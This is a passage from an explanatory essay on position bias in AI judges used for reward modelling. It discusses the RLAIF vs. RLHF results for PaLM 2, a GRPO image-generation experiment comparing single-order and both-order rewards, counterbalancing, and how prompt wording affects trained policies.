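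Rewards such as J1's are safer because they require the judge's answer to be correct as well as consistent, but they rely on the original labels to define what is correct. If uneven display made one source's responses win too often in those labels, the trained judge will learn that false preference and apply it in both orders. Order-consistency training therefore corrects the judge's own position bias but not a bias toward one source that is already in the labels.

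### Is random position bias harmless at scale?

Developers can arguably ignore position bias if they randomise order and collect many labels. If the order effect is constant, the better response still wins more than half of its comparisons on average. The reward model therefore learns to score the better response higher, and a smaller λ makes up for much of the shrinkage in the score differences.

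Results from Google's PaLM 2 models give this argument some support. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2 compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same slot twice on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model chose the first slot 94% of the time, while the middle one chose the second slot 91% of the time and the smallest did so 99% of the time. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds more severe position bias in newer models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, though it tests the position of answer options and of information in a prompt, not preferences between responses.

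Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders and trained reward models on the results. Averaging can preserve a preference that is lost when only the two verdicts are recorded. For example, a judge might give response A a 95% chance of being better when A comes second and a 20% chance when it comes first. The verdicts conflict because the response shown second wins both times, but A's average is 57.5%, a slight preference for A.

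They then used the reward models to train summarisation policies, starting from a model that had already learned from example summaries. People preferred the policy trained on the largest model's labels to this starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on the smallest model's labels 68% of the time. The reward models differed more, agreeing with people on 74.2% of pairs when trained on the largest model's labels and 66.4% when trained on the smallest's. The smallest model followed position on more than half of the pairs, but its labels still produced a useful policy when averaged over both orders.

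This doesn't show that the bias was harmless, because the labellers also differed in general ability and no policy was trained on judgments from only one display order. In the same study, people also preferred a policy trained on scores for individual responses to one trained on comparisons, 60% to 40%, with labellers of the same size. Scoring responses individually involves no display order, but this method also skipped the separate reward model, so several things could explain the preference.

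There are three reasons to doubt that random position bias is harmless in general. The first is that it increases the number of labels needed. With the worked example's order term, a developer who ignores order needs about 2.7 times as many labels as they would without an order effect to identify the better response with the same confidence. Fitting an order term reduces this to about 1.7 times.

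Another reason is that the bias cancels only if both responses gain equally from the favoured position. In one study mentioned earlier, order affected the verdict only when one answer contained what looked like citations. Suppose an answer with citations gains 1.5 log-odds from coming first, while an equally good answer without them gains 0.5. The answer with citations wins 82% of comparisons when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, or 60% overall. The reward model then learns to score answers with citations 0.40 log-odds higher, even if the developer balances the order perfectly.

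Noise from order-dependent judgments may not cancel out enough during reinforcement learning. A fixed dataset can contain many labels for similar responses, but in reinforcement learning each new response gets only a few judgments and is discarded after one update. Some of the noise averages out across updates, but each update is still less accurate.

### Following the effect to a trained policy

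In the most direct experiment so far, *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) trained image generators with GRPO, using an AI judge to compare images made from the same prompt. One version of the reward used a single display order and the other used both. Across 16 single-order runs with different random seeds and 200 training steps each, the first-shown image won 62.5% of 716,800 comparisons.

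In the single-order version, the first image generated for a prompt earned an average reward of 0.625 and the last earned 0.376. With both orders, the average was 0.50 regardless of when the image was generated. Generation order is unrelated to an image's content, so this bias added noise without favouring any style. The single-order version still finished 3.84 points behind.

The single-order reward did much more damage when the researchers used it to pick the best of eight images, without any training. Results were 16.4 points worse, because the choice often depended on an image's place in the sequence. The loss may have been smaller in training because training spread the same errors over many updates.

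The paper calls these results consistent with position bias but not proof that position bias caused them. A reward based on both orders uses two verdicts per pair, which also reduces ordinary noise. Judging each pair twice in the same order would show how much of the 3.84 points came from position.

Counterbalancing could remove most of this noise without extra judgments. Suppose eight images are each compared once with the other seven. If the lower-numbered image always comes first, the number of times an image comes first ranges from seven for image 1 to zero for image 8, with a variance of 5.25. Arranging the pairs so that every image comes first three or four times would cut the variance to 0.25, while flipping a coin for each pair would only reduce it to 1.75.

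Other studies train policies but don't isolate the effect of presentation. In the Rubric-ARM paper, the same language model averaged 55.4 across benchmarks when trained with Rubric-ARM as the judge and 52.3 when trained with RM-R1, which was more sensitive to order. But the judges differed in many other ways, including accuracy. *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports lower position bias in its video reward model and better-looking videos from a generator trained with it, but doesn't test whether one caused the other. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* leaves the effect of rubric score order on model training to future work.

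Some evidence suggests that the wording of a question can affect the policy trained on the answers. Lee and colleagues trained summarisation policies on labels from two prompts. One essentially asked which summary was better, while the other gave detailed instructions and asked for reasoning first. The reward model from the simple prompt agreed with people more often (77.9% versus 74.2%), but the detailed prompt led to the better policy. The prompts differed in more than wording, since only one asked for reasoning, but the reversal still means that agreement with human labels isn't enough to determine which prompt is better for training. They argue that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.
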